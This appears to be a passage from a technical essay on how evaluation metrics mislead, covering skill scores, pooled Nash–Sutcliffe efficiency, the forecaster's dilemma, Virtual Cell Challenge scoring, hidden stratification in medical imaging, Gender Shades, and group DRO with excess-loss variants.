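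Shared errors cause the opposite problem. In the Tahoe-100M drug screen, two halves of one well agreed much better than separate wells given the same drug, so a ceiling based on halves would be too high. A model with a correlation of 0.6 would have a corrected score of about 0.63 if the reliability were 0.90, as is typical of halves, and about 0.81 if it were 0.55, as is typical of separate wells. The right ceiling requires repeats that differ in everything except the treatment.

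### Small denominators

Percentage errors become very large when the outcome is near zero, as the bicycle rentals showed. They also favour low predictions. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 50 or 150. A forecast of 100 has percentage errors of 100% and 33%, which average 67%. A forecast of 50 has errors of 0% and 67%, which average 33%. Both forecasts have a mean absolute error of 50, so there is no good reason to score the lower one better.

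Dividing by a baseline's error instead has a similar weakness when the baseline is nearly perfect. The table gives the MAE of a model and a baseline in predicting the electricity use of three buildings. The third is a closed warehouse, where copying the last reading is almost always right.

| Building | Model's MAE (kWh) | Baseline's MAE (kWh) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 50 | 100 | 0.5 |
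| School | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Closed warehouse | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |

There are three common ways to summarise this, and they disagree:

| Summary | Calculation | Result | If the warehouse baseline's MAE were 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of ratios | (0.5 + 0.5 + 10)/3 | 3.67 | 33.67 |
| Ratio of means | 56/110.1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Geometric mean of ratios | (0.5 × 0.5 × 10)^(1/3) | 1.36 | 2.92 |

The model's error is nearly four times the baseline's by the first summary and about half by the second. An average of skill scores has the same defect as the mean of ratios, because each skill score is 1 minus a ratio. Here the average skill is −2.67, even though the model halves the error in two buildings out of three.

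The mean of ratios also depends on which method's error is in the denominator. If we divide the baseline's error by the model's, the ratios are 2, 2 and 0.1, and their mean of 1.37 makes the baseline look worse, even though dividing the model's error by the baseline's made the model look worse. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction because swapping the methods only inverts it, from 1.36 to 1/1.36.

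However, the geometric mean gives equal weight to halving the error in a hospital and in a warehouse, and a single ratio of zero makes the whole average zero. A common precaution is to limit each ratio to a fixed range before averaging. The ratio of means is better when all the errors have the same unit and the same cost per unit. An electricity supplier that serves all three buildings, for example, would prefer the model. The ratio of means is meaningless for tasks in different units, because changing one task from kilowatt-hours to watt-hours would change the result. In either case, listing the ratio for each task would have shown that the problem was the warehouse.

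### Skill scores can reward dishonest forecasts

A scoring rule for probabilities is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is proper, but a skill score built from it is in general not proper.

Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and the baseline always forecasts 20%. On one particular day a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 50%. Her Brier score will be (1 − p)² if it rains and p² if it stays dry, where p is the probability she reports. The baseline's will be 0.64 or 0.04. Her expected skill is

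1 − [0.5 × (1 − p)²/0.64 + 0.5 × p²/0.04]

A forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 50%. Her skill for the day is one minus the ratio of her squared error to that of a baseline that forecasts 20%. The baseline's squared error is 0.04 on a dry day and 0.64 on a rainy day, so her own squared error counts 16 times as much when it is dry. Her expected skill is −2.32 if she reports 50%, and it is highest, at 0.26, if she reports about 6%.

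The distortion arises because the denominator depends on the outcome. Averaging the Brier scores of the forecaster and the baseline over many days, and dividing only once, removes most of it, because no single day then changes the denominator much. Taking the denominator from an earlier period, as MASE does, removes all of it. The skill score is then just the Brier score on another scale, so a forecaster again gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities it believes.

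### Pooling

Combining periods or places can also give a model a higher skill score than it has in any one of them. Klotz, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Note*, give the example of a river model whose Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency is 0.77 in one period and 0.75 in a second, which contains a large flood. For both periods together it is 0.80.

The cause is the denominator. In period k, let Eₖ be the sum of squared errors and Sₖ the sum of squared differences between the flow and that period's own mean. The efficiency is 1 − Eₖ/Sₖ. When we combine the periods, the errors simply add up, but the flow now varies around a common mean, and this adds a term:

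Efficiency for all periods = 1 − (E₁ + E₂) / (S₁ + S₂ + B)

B grows with the difference between the average flows of the two periods. Without B, the combined fraction would be a weighted average of the two separate fractions, and the combined efficiency would lie between 0.75 and 0.77. Because B can only make the denominator larger, the combined efficiency is at least as high as the worse period's and can exceed the better one's. In this example, the separate fractions are 0.23 and 0.25 and the combined fraction is 0.20, so B must account for roughly 13 to 20% of the total variation in flow.

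As an extreme example, suppose the flow is 1, 2 and 3 on three dry days and 11, 12 and 13 on three wet days. A model predicts 2 on every dry day and 12 on every wet day. These are the period means, so its efficiency within each period is 0. Over all six days, the squared errors add up to 4 and the squared deviations from the overall mean add up to 154, so its efficiency is 0.97, even though it captures only the difference between the seasons. The drug-mean oracle's high correlation also came from differences between groups.

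Splitting the data can mislead too. In a dry river basin, Klotz and colleagues found a model with an efficiency above 0.7 overall but below zero in four individual years, two of them below −0.5. The low values were mostly due to a small denominator rather than a failure of the model, because the outcomes varied little in those years, as on the Delft holidays. In another year, the efficiency was above zero although the model did badly.

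Klotz and colleagues show that a fixed denominator removes the effect. They divide the mean squared error (MSE) of every period by the variance of the flow in one reference period, such as the training data, so the combined score is always an average of the separate ones. Plain averages such as MSE do not have this problem.

This makes the scores consistent but doesn't show which baseline is right. With the variance of all six days as the fixed denominator, the model in the extreme example scores 0.97 in the dry period, in the wet period and overall. The seasonal means are the right baseline for testing whether it can predict changes within a season, and against them its skill is 0 however the days are grouped. Klotz and colleagues suggest evaluating models with several measures that suit the application, rather than replacing the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency with their version.

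### Judging forecasts only on extremes

Scoring a model only on the cases where a large departure happened rewards exaggerated predictions, even when the researchers select those cases without bias towards a particular model.

If the deviation (variance 2) and the noise (variance 1) in the worked example are normally distributed, an observed departure of 6 kWh consists, on average, of 4 kWh of deviation and 2 kWh of noise. A departure that large usually includes some noise in the same direction. The perfect model, which predicts the deviation exactly, therefore seems to underestimate the departure in these hours by a third. A model whose predicted departures are 1.5 times as large gets these hours right on average.

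| Model | MSE over all hours | MSE over hours with a departure of 6 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| Perfect, with departures multiplied by 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) call this the *Forecaster's Dilemma*. A forecaster who expects to be judged only after disasters has a reason to predict disaster every time. Lerch and colleagues also point out that this selection harms skilful forecasters most when the noise is large. If the noise variance in the example were 9 instead of 1, the perfect model would seem to miss 82% of every extreme departure.

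The dilemma bears on the argument about AI weather models and broken records. The AI models' errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record, but the perfect model's errors in the example grow in the same way, since it misses a third of every large departure. So that pattern alone can't show whether the AI models extrapolate. The physics model did better on the same cases, and the difference Wessel and colleagues pointed out between forecasting one outcome and forecasting the average may explain part of its lead.

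For probability forecasts, the remedy is to weight the thresholds and not the cases. A standard score for a full forecast distribution, the continuous ranked probability score, adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold z. The weighted version is

Weighted score = ∫ w(z) [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome y will be at most z, and 1(y ≤ z) is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. To concentrate on heat above 38 °C, a researcher sets the weight w(z) to 1 above 38 and 0 below. Every day still counts, including mild ones. If a forecaster gave a high chance of extreme heat on a mild day, the score penalises the false alarm. The score remains proper because each Brier score in it is proper.

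The effect appears even with one threshold. Suppose temperatures exceed 38 °C on 10 days out of 100, and nobody can predict which ones. An honest forecaster gives a 10% chance every day, and an alarmist gives 100%. On the 10 hot days alone, the alarmist has a perfect Brier score of 0 and the honest forecaster has 0.81. Over all 100 days, the honest forecaster has 0.09 and the alarmist 0.90.

Weighted scores often measure something slightly different from what users want to know. As the records showed, most of an improvement can come from days on which nothing happened. Researchers who want to know how well a model forecasts severe heat can also select cases by what the model forecast. If the temperature averages 40 °C over all the days for which the model predicted 40 °C, its forecasts at that level are unbiased. A perfect model passes this test. Selecting cases by something known in advance,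 such as holidays, is also safe.

### Optimising for the score

When a prize depends on a score, competitors will find out what the score rewards. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, held its first Virtual Cell Challenge, which asked teams to predict how turning down individual genes changes human embryonic stem cells. According to the institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, more than 1,200 teams submitted results.

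The ranking combined the mean absolute error over all genes, the differential expression score and the perturbation discrimination score. The differential expression score measured whether a model found the right set of responding genes. The perturbation discrimination score, a version of Systema's centroid accuracy with a different distance measure, is 1 for a perfect match and about 0.5 for guessing.

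Almost all models did worse than the baseline on mean absolute error. The organisers had expected the average cell to be hard to improve on, because noise makes up so much of the measured expression. But they did not penalise teams for doing worse than the baseline, whether a team's error was 1% higher or ten times as large. The leading teams concentrated on the other two measures.

The discrimination score had a weakness of its own, which the team that finished third analysed in public. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*, showed that the score rises when a model multiplies all its predicted effects by a large number. The competition measured closeness by adding up the absolute differences over all genes. Suppose there are three genes. Perturbation A changes them by (4, 0, 0) and perturbation B, which is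 weak, by (0, 0, 1). A model tries to predict A:

| Prediction for A | Distance to A | Distance to B | Closest match | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change: (0, 0, 0) | 4 | 1 | B | 1.33 |
| (1, 2, 0) | 5 | 4 | B | 1.67 |
| The same, doubled: (2, 4, 0) | 6 | 7 | A | 2.00 |

Doubling the prediction adds no information and increases the error, but the prediction now matches the right perturbation. Small predictions lie close to weak effects whatever their direction, while large ones do not, so after scaling up, the ranking depends on the pattern of the changes. The score therefore rises quickly with the scale and then levels off.

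Liu and colleagues also tried a very simple prediction on real data, copying the effects of 115 perturbations from K562 cells to stem cells. The discrimination score was barely above 0.5. With cosine similarity, which ignores size, the same predictions scored nearly 0.8. Scaling each prediction to the total size of the true effect did not improve the original score, so the problem was not only that the predictions were too small.

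Liu and colleagues describe the sensitivity to scale as a property of the distance measure rather than a way of hacking it, and the organisers broadly agree. The third-placed team's own model multiplied its predictions by a factor chosen on the training data. The rules allow this, but it would mislead a biologist who took the predicted sizes at face value. Liu and colleagues suggest either using cosine similarity, which is easier to score well on, or fixing the total size of every prediction, which is stricter.

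Participants disagreed about how much this mattered. According to lcmchris's *virtual cell challenge*, the discrimination score came to decide the competition almost alone. The organisers say teams still needed real biological signal to do well on responding genes. *How did we get a regression model to the top*, by Turbine, a company that competed, defends the measures as less flawed than critics claimed and argues that the right measure depends on the application. Partway through the competition, the organisers added a Generalist Prize for the best average rank over seven measures, and Altos Labs won it.

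For the second edition, the organisers changed both the task and the scoring. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that a narrow scoring function invites optimisation against the metric instead of the biology. Teams had to predict the effects of turning down genes in cell lines for which they received only untreated cells. They could use any other data. The scoring program, *cell_eval2*, lists six measures:

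| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Discrimination by cosine similarity | Whether predictions for different genes are distinguishable, whatever their size |
| Squared error, corrected for sampling noise | The size of the error in expression |
| Direction fidelity | Whether the predicted directions of change are right |
| Direction reach | How far down the list of genes the directions stay right |
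| Overlap of responding genes | Whether the model finds the same set of genes as the experiment |
| Error in fold changes | Whether the predicted changes are the right size |

On each measure, 0 is the score of a baseline that predicts the mean response, and 1 is the score of a repeat of the experiment. This is like completeness, with a replicate instead of the noise floor. Larger predictions no longer improve a team's discrimination score, and they now worsen its scores on the two error measures.

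Illumina (2026), the DNA-sequencing company, announced on 19 November that its laboratory had won Arc's virtual cell competition. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives its score as 0.4399. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second with 0.3348, and a team from the drug company Xaira Therapeutics came third with 0.3263. Second and seventh place were only 0.0198 apart. Some of that difference has little to do with biology, since changing only how a model generates individual cells from the same average prediction could move the score by 0.004, about twice the gap between third and fourth.

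The leading teams mostly started from real experiments on other cells and adjusted the measured effects to the new cell line. Of the 300 test genes, 277 were already in public K562 data. Such a method can beat the mean response without learning anything about the new cells, because it uses each gene's effect in other cell lines and the mean response does not. The 0 on the scale is therefore a weak reference for the question the organisers most wanted to answer.

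DeepTech深科技 reports that Arc's own analysis suggests this happened. For the ten best models on the validation data, the predicted effects of the same gene in different cell lines had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with only 0.55 for the measured effects. Noise in the measurements probably explains some of the gap, since it lowers the measured similarity but need not affect the predictions. David Burke, one of Arc's advisers, said the models do not yet add much to a direct measurement in another cell line.

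The models also predicted too many responding genes. A typical perturbation in the validation data significantly changed 22 to 44 genes, but Illumina's model predicted a median of about 500. Scoring on six measures made it harder to win by exaggeration alone, but a model that flags more than ten times too many genes still came first by a wide margin.

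## Failures concentrated in subgroups

A model that misses the effects of gene perturbations is slightly wrong in many cases. Other models are right in most cases and badly wrong in one kind of case, such as patients with an unusual form of a disease. The average hides these failures too, because each group affects it only in proportion to its size:

Average error = Σ (group's share of the cases) × (group's error)

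Suppose a model mislabels 2% of ordinary X-rays and 50% of those that show a rare condition.

| Share of X-rays with the rare condition | Average error |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 1% | 2.48% |
| 5% | 4.4% |
| 20% | 11.6% |

If 1% of X-rays show the rare condition, cutting the error on them from 50% to 2% would lower the average error by 0.48 percentage points. Cutting the error on ordinary X-rays from 2% to 1.5% would lower it by slightly more, so a developer who looks only at the average has no reason to fix the rare condition first.

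### Hidden stratification in medical images

In medicine, the neglected group is often one that nobody has labelled. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) called this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look different, and a model can do well on the label overall while failing on some types of tumour.

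Their best-known example is pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. The usual treatment is a tube called a chest drain. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and found that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.87 for all pneumothoraces, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

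About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so the score mostly reflected performance on patients who had already been diagnosed and treated. The model did worst on untreated patients, whose condition can be fatal.

A second network detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures but only 91.1% of the 81 fractures through the neck of the thigh bone. It therefore missed about 12 fractures, and about seven of them were in this group, which made up 13% of the total.

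### Commercial gender classifiers

The neglected group can also be scarce in the test data. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. Two existing collections of face photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%), so Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by gender and skin type.

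The table gives the error rates for two of the services. Its last two rows show how the average depends on the mix of faces. The last row weights the same error rates by each group's share of IJB-A, one of the existing collections.

| Group | Share of parliament photographs | Share of IJB-A | Microsoft's error | IBM's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 4.4% | 20.8% | 34.7% |
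| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 16.0% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 20.2% | 1.7% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Average, parliament mix | | | 6.3% | 12.1% |
| Average, IJB-A mix | | | 2.2% | 5.1% |

With the IJB-A mix, both services would have had less than half the average error, although their error in each group is the same.

Splitting the data by gender alone or skin type alone would have shown only part of the problem. Microsoft's error was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, but 20.8% for darker-skinned women. *Gender Shades* reports that all of Microsoft's errors on the South African photographs were on darker-skinned women, so differences in photo quality between countries do not fully explain the gap. These tests describe the services as they were in April and May 2017.

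### Newer models

More recent studies of medical models find the same kind of failure. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined models that detect abnormalities in mammograms. The models were more likely to miss an abnormality when the image showed architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue. This held after the researchers adjusted for breast density, race and age. Race had no significant association with missed abnormalities, which shows why it helps to consider several features together. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI for cancer pathology, lists hidden stratification among the main reasons systems with a high overall AUC fail on rare or aggressive variants.

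For language models, a single score often covers questions on many subjects. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, tested 36 open models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each model, they grouped questions to which the model responded in a similar way, and measured its accuracy aᵢ in each group. They then calculated a score called harmony:

pᵢ ∝ wᵢ × exp[−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²]

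Harmony = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k

Here wᵢ is the group's share of the questions, μ is the model's overall accuracy, k is the number of groups, and b sets how big a difference counts as large. Harmony is 1 when the groups are equally large and the model is equally accurate on all of them.

The researchers then removed some of the near-duplicate questions, which made the groups more even. Accuracy barely changed on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions with high harmony, but it often shifted significantly on PubMedQA, which covers medical research. A model's PubMedQA score therefore depends a good deal on how many questions of each kind the benchmark contains.

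The harmony score does not show how large the differences between groups are. Uzunoğlu and colleagues set its parameter b from the typical spread of the accuracies, so the score adjusts to the spread it is meant to measure. A model with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% on three equal groups has a harmony of about 0.98, and so does a model with 68%, 70% and 72%. A table of the accuracies is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust the model on one subject.

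### Training for the worst group

The simplest measure of a concentrated failure is worst-group error, the highest average error in any of a chosen set of groups. Developers can also train a model to reduce it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used a method called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which is the error that training tries to reduce. Group DRO minimises the loss in whichever group has the highest:

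minimise over models: maximum over groups g of (average loss in g)

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and works as follows:

1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Draw some training cases from one group and compute the model's loss on them.
3. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the model as in ordinary training, but multiply the size of the change by the group's weight.
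5. Return to step 2 with another group.

Suppose two groups have losses of 1.2 and 0.2, and η is 0.1. After one update for each group, their weights are 0.525 and 0.475. If the losses stayed the same, the first group's weight would reach 0.88 after 20 rounds. In practice, its loss falls as its weight grows, and the weights then shift towards whichever group has the highest loss.

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three tasks with known groups. In Waterbirds, the model must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the researchers placed most waterbirds on a background of water and most landbirds on land. In CelebA, it must recognise hair colour, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, it must decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and contradictions often contain words such as "never". They compared group DRO with ordinary training and with a simpler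 method that samples all groups equally often. The table gives the average accuracy, then the accuracy in the worst group.

| Task | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy by 11 to 41 points and lowered the average by 1 to 4 points. The Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images, and only 56 of them show a waterbird on land. Misclassifying 40% of those 56 adds only 0.5 points to the average error, so correcting those mistakes barely improves the average that ordinary training optimizes.

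Group DRO worked only when the researchers stopped the network from memorising its training data. A large network can fit every training case, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups, so reweighting the groups has little effect. With standard settings on CelebA, the worst group's accuracy was 41.1% for both ordinary training and group DRO. A much stronger penalty on large network weights raised it to 86.7% for group DRO but lowered it to 37.8% for ordinary training. Such a penalty pushes a model towards the dominant pattern, as an earlier section explained.

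### When the worst group is only the noisiest

Worst-group error can also be misleading, because a group can have the highest error when its outcomes are hard to predict, even if the model has learned nearly everything there is to learn about it. Suppose group X has an error of 10 and a noise floor of 9.5, and group Y has an error of 4 and a noise floor of 1. X has the higher error, but even a perfect model could reduce it by only 0.5. The excess risk, the error above the noise floor, is 3 for Y, so Y has far more room for improvement.

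Group DRO can do real damage here. Suppose a developer has to choose between the current model and two alternatives:

| Model | Error in X | Error in Y | Worst-group error | Worst excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 10 | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Alternative 1 | 9.7 | 9 | 9.7 | 8 |
| Alternative 2 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 10.5 | 1 |

Group DRO selects alternative 1, which lowers the error in X by 0.3 but more than doubles it in Y. Ranking by excess risk selects alternative 2, whose error is close to the floor in both groups.

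Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a collection of bone and joint X-rays, each labelled normal or abnormal. A model's AUC was 0.98 for images that showed metal hardware but only 0.76 for images that showed degenerative joint disease. When a radiologist checked the labels, only 60% of the images with degenerative disease were labelled abnormal. Part of the apparent failure may therefore come from wrong labels, which a better model could not fix.

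### Training on excess loss

The remedy is to subtract a reference from each group's loss before looking for the worst group. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) did this for models that predict text. It measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. Training on a mixture of 10% reviews and 90% news raised it to 43, because the model mainly learned to predict news.

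Oren and colleagues used an algorithm that sorted the training sentences into ten topics, and then gave more weight to the topics with the highest excess loss:

Excess loss for a topic = (model's average loss on the topic) − (average loss of the best possible model for that topic)

A model's excess loss on a topic is its loss minus the topic's entropy, which equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the topic's true distribution of sentences and the model's. On a mixture of reviews and news, training to equalise excess loss across topics lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training. Without the subtraction, the model was less robust, because equalising the raw losses made it concentrate almost entirely on news, which is harder to predict than reviews.

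Nobody knows the loss of the best possible model for a topic, so Oren and colleagues estimated it with a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. This model is far from the best possible one, but they point out that an error that is the same for every topic doesn't affect the comparison between topics. In the example with X and Y, if the estimated floors are both 2 too high, at 11.5 and 3, the excess losses become −1.5 and 1, and Y is still 2.5 above X. Unequal errors do affect the comparison. If the estimated floors were 10 and 4, neither group would appear to have any excess loss.

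Agarwal and Zhang (2022) analyse this idea theoretically in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. They consider a model that may face any of several mixtures of the training data. Its regret on a mixture is its error there minus the error of the best model in the same family for that mixture. They show that minimising the worst raw error does not guarantee a small regret everywhere, and they propose minimising the worst regret instead. Regret can be smaller than excess risk, because even the best model in the family may have an error well above the noise floor. If no model in the family could get the error in Y below 3, the regret in Y would be 1, although the excess risk is 3.

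Developers of language models have to decide how much text to use from each source, such as websites, books and computer code. *DoReMi* (2023) uses excess loss to make this choice. The method first trains a small reference model on the original mixture. It then trains a second small model with group DRO, which gives a source more weight when the second model's loss on it is high compared with the reference model's. The average weights set the mixture for a large model. These weights still worked for models 30 times larger, and training on the Pile, a standard collection of text, was 2.6 times faster.

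DoReMi computes excess loss relative to an ordinary trained model, so the excess loss does not measure the distance from the noise floor. If both small models do equally badly on a source, its excess loss is zero, even if a larger model could learn much more from it.

### When a better average goes with a worse subgroup

Choosing the model with the best average can be unsafe because that model may not be the best for every group. Several studies had found that a model's accuracy on new kinds of data rises almost in a straight line with its accuracy on familiar data, but Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, found a curved relationship between accuracy on different groups. They trained 500 models on each of several image data sets in which about 90% of the cases belonged to a majority group and 10% to a minority group. When they plotted each model's accuracy on the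 minority against its accuracy on the majority, the points formed a crescent, which they call a "moon shape".

The curve relating models' performance on the majority subgroup to their performance on the minority bent most where the training data contained a misleading cue, such as cats appearing mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. Controlled experiments confirmed that the curve bent more when the cue was stronger. In parts of the curve, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority.

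The average still rewards such models. With a 90/10 split, a gain of one point on the majority makes up for a loss of up to nine points on the minority:

| Model | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Average with a 90/10 split | Average with a 50/50 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 87% | 75% |
| 2 | 95% | 40% | 89.5% | 67.5% |

Researchers often test models on data from a new source to catch this, but these tests report averages too. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality. The training images came from four collections, and the test images from a fifth. Across the models, accuracy on the training sources had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy over all 71,433 test images.

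The researchers then searched for a subset of test images on which this relationship reversed. Their method, OODSelect, gives each image a number between 0 and 1 and adjusts the numbers to make the correlation as low as possible for a subset of a given size. They calculated the final correlation with models not used in the search, so that the result would not depend on the models that were. On a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60, meaning that models that did better on data from the original sources tended to do worse on these images.

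Both results can be true because the remaining 23% of images can outweigh the rest. For example:

| Model | Training sources | Selected 77% of new images | Other 23% | All new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 50% | 69% |
| B | 85% | 73% | 80% | 75% |

Model B looks better on the new source as a whole but is worse on most of its images.

The size of these subsets varied a lot between data sets. In each case below, the correlation across models on the subset was −0.3 or lower:

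| Test data | Images or texts in the full test set | Largest subset found |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Tumour slides, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 |

The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets and was close to zero on the images that models misclassified most often, so the reversal does not come from hard images in general. However, the 77% figure comes from a search for the worst case. It does not mean that better models are worse for 77% of patients individually, and a correlation of −0.60 does not measure how much accuracy the better models lose. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* makes the stronger claim that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst for up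 to 75% of patients at the second.

Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the reversal to misleading cues, which the next section covers. Wrong labels may also contribute. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the type of object was linked to the region. When they also corrupted many of the labels and let the models memorise them, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data became negatively correlated. With clean labels the correlation was positive, even though object type was still linked to region. In a simulation with noisy labels, more training data made accuracy on new data worse.

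The pattern may be different for general-purpose models. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested models that learn from images and text together, without training them on these tasks. On the selected subsets, the models' correlations were all positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers don't take this as evidence of robustness, because the public test images may have been in the models' training data, or the original and new sources may be equally unlike that data.

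### Finding the groups

Group DRO requires someone to choose the groups and a group label for every training case. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures that matter to doctors often occur in groups that developers' records don't identify. Hospital records usually include age and sex, for example, but may not say whether an X-ray shows a chest drain.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find hidden groups. Experts can list and label the groups in advance, but this is slow and misses groups they did not think of. They can also look through the model's mistakes, which is how the radiologist noticed the drains, but they may overlook a rare pattern. The third way is to use an algorithm to cluster the images by the network's internal representation. On the pneumothorax images, 17% of the cluster with the most errors had drains, compared with 84% of the cluster with the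 fewest, so clustering would have pointed to the problem. On the bone X-rays, the two clusters had similar shares of images with metal hardware, at 29% and 26%.

One reason clustering can fail is that training teaches a network to ignore details that don't help it predict the label. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that such details, including differences in how a machine took the image, may still degrade the network's performance. OODSelect avoids this problem because it needs only models' right and wrong answers, but it takes up to 4,200 trained models per data set. Approximate groups may be good enough for some purposes. Sagawa and colleagues found signs that group DRO keeps its worst-group accuracy high even when the groups are imperfect.

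### Small groups

Error rates estimated from small subgroups are uncertain. The hip-fracture network detected about 90% of 38 subtle fractures, with a 95% confidence interval from about 76% to 96%.

The highest measured error among many groups tends to overstate the true worst-group error, because it often comes from a group whose test cases happened to be unusually hard for the model. Suppose a model has a true error of 10% in each of 20 groups. With 50 test cases per group, the highest measured error will be about 18% on average. With 5,000 cases per group, it will be about 11%. The same model's measured worst-group error therefore tends to be higher on a benchmark with many small groups than on one with fewer, larger groups.

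Researchers can correct for this by identifying the worst group on one half of the test data and measuring its error on the other half. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* asks developers to report results for each subgroup with confidence intervals, which would also show readers how uncertain an estimate from 38 cases is. Estimates of excess risk are even less certain, because the noise floor of a small group is uncertain too.

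### Hiding a gap without closing it

A developer who finds a difference between groups may want to remove it from the model's output. In education, some models predict how likely a student is to answer the next question correctly, and tutoring software uses these predictions to decide who gets help. If students from poorer areas do worse on average, the model will predict this. A common fairness remedy removes information about the group from the model so that both groups get the same average prediction.

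Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, calculated what this costs. For a model that does not use the group label itself, the smallest possible increase in mean squared error over the best predictor is

Extra error = p₀p₁Δ² / R²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the two groups' shares of the students, Δ is the difference between the groups' average predictions, and R² is the share of the variation in group membership that the model's inputs explain. If the groups are equally large, Δ is 0.2 and R² is 0.5, the extra error is 0.25 × 0.04 / 0.5 = 0.02. For the same Δ, the extra error is larger when R² is lower, because a model whose inputs barely distinguish the groups has to change many individual predictions to bring the two averages together.

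On real data from learning platforms, one such correction raised the Brier score of a neural network by only 0.021 on average. But the corrected model overestimates students who are behind and underestimates the others, so software that offers help to students with low predicted scores would offer less of it to those who need it most.

Hounzinhin and colleagues also propose a way to estimate how much a correction will reduce performance before applying it. On data from the platform Eedi, the measured reduction was within the predicted range in all five tests, and the smaller gap carried over to new classes in four of them. On data from new schools using another platform, ASSISTments, the procedure gave no estimate because the information about the groups was too weak. The researchers tested a tutor only in simulations, not with real students. In those simulations, the size of the budget for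 extra help and the goal set for the software mattered more than removing the group information.

The gap in error between groups can also shrink without anyone benefiting. In the example with X and Y, raising the error in Y from 4 to 10 would close the gap. Worst-group error would stay at 10, so the change would not count as an improvement under group DRO or a measure of excess risk, but a developer who reported only the gap could present it as progress.

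## Good predictions from the wrong rule

A model can predict well in every group of a test set and still follow the wrong rule. For example, the rules y = x and y = x² agree when x is 0 or 1. If a test set contains only those two inputs, a model that has learned the wrong rule has the same error as one that has learned the right rule. It also has the same skill score, completeness, deviation score and worst-group error, because these all depend only on the predictions and outcomes in the test set. The two models give different predictions at other inputs, such as x = 2.

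In a subgroup failure, by contrast, the bad cases are already in the test data. The radiologist in the chest X-ray study could find the problem by sorting the test images. Sorting doesn't help if the test set has few or no inputs on which the right and wrong rules disagree.

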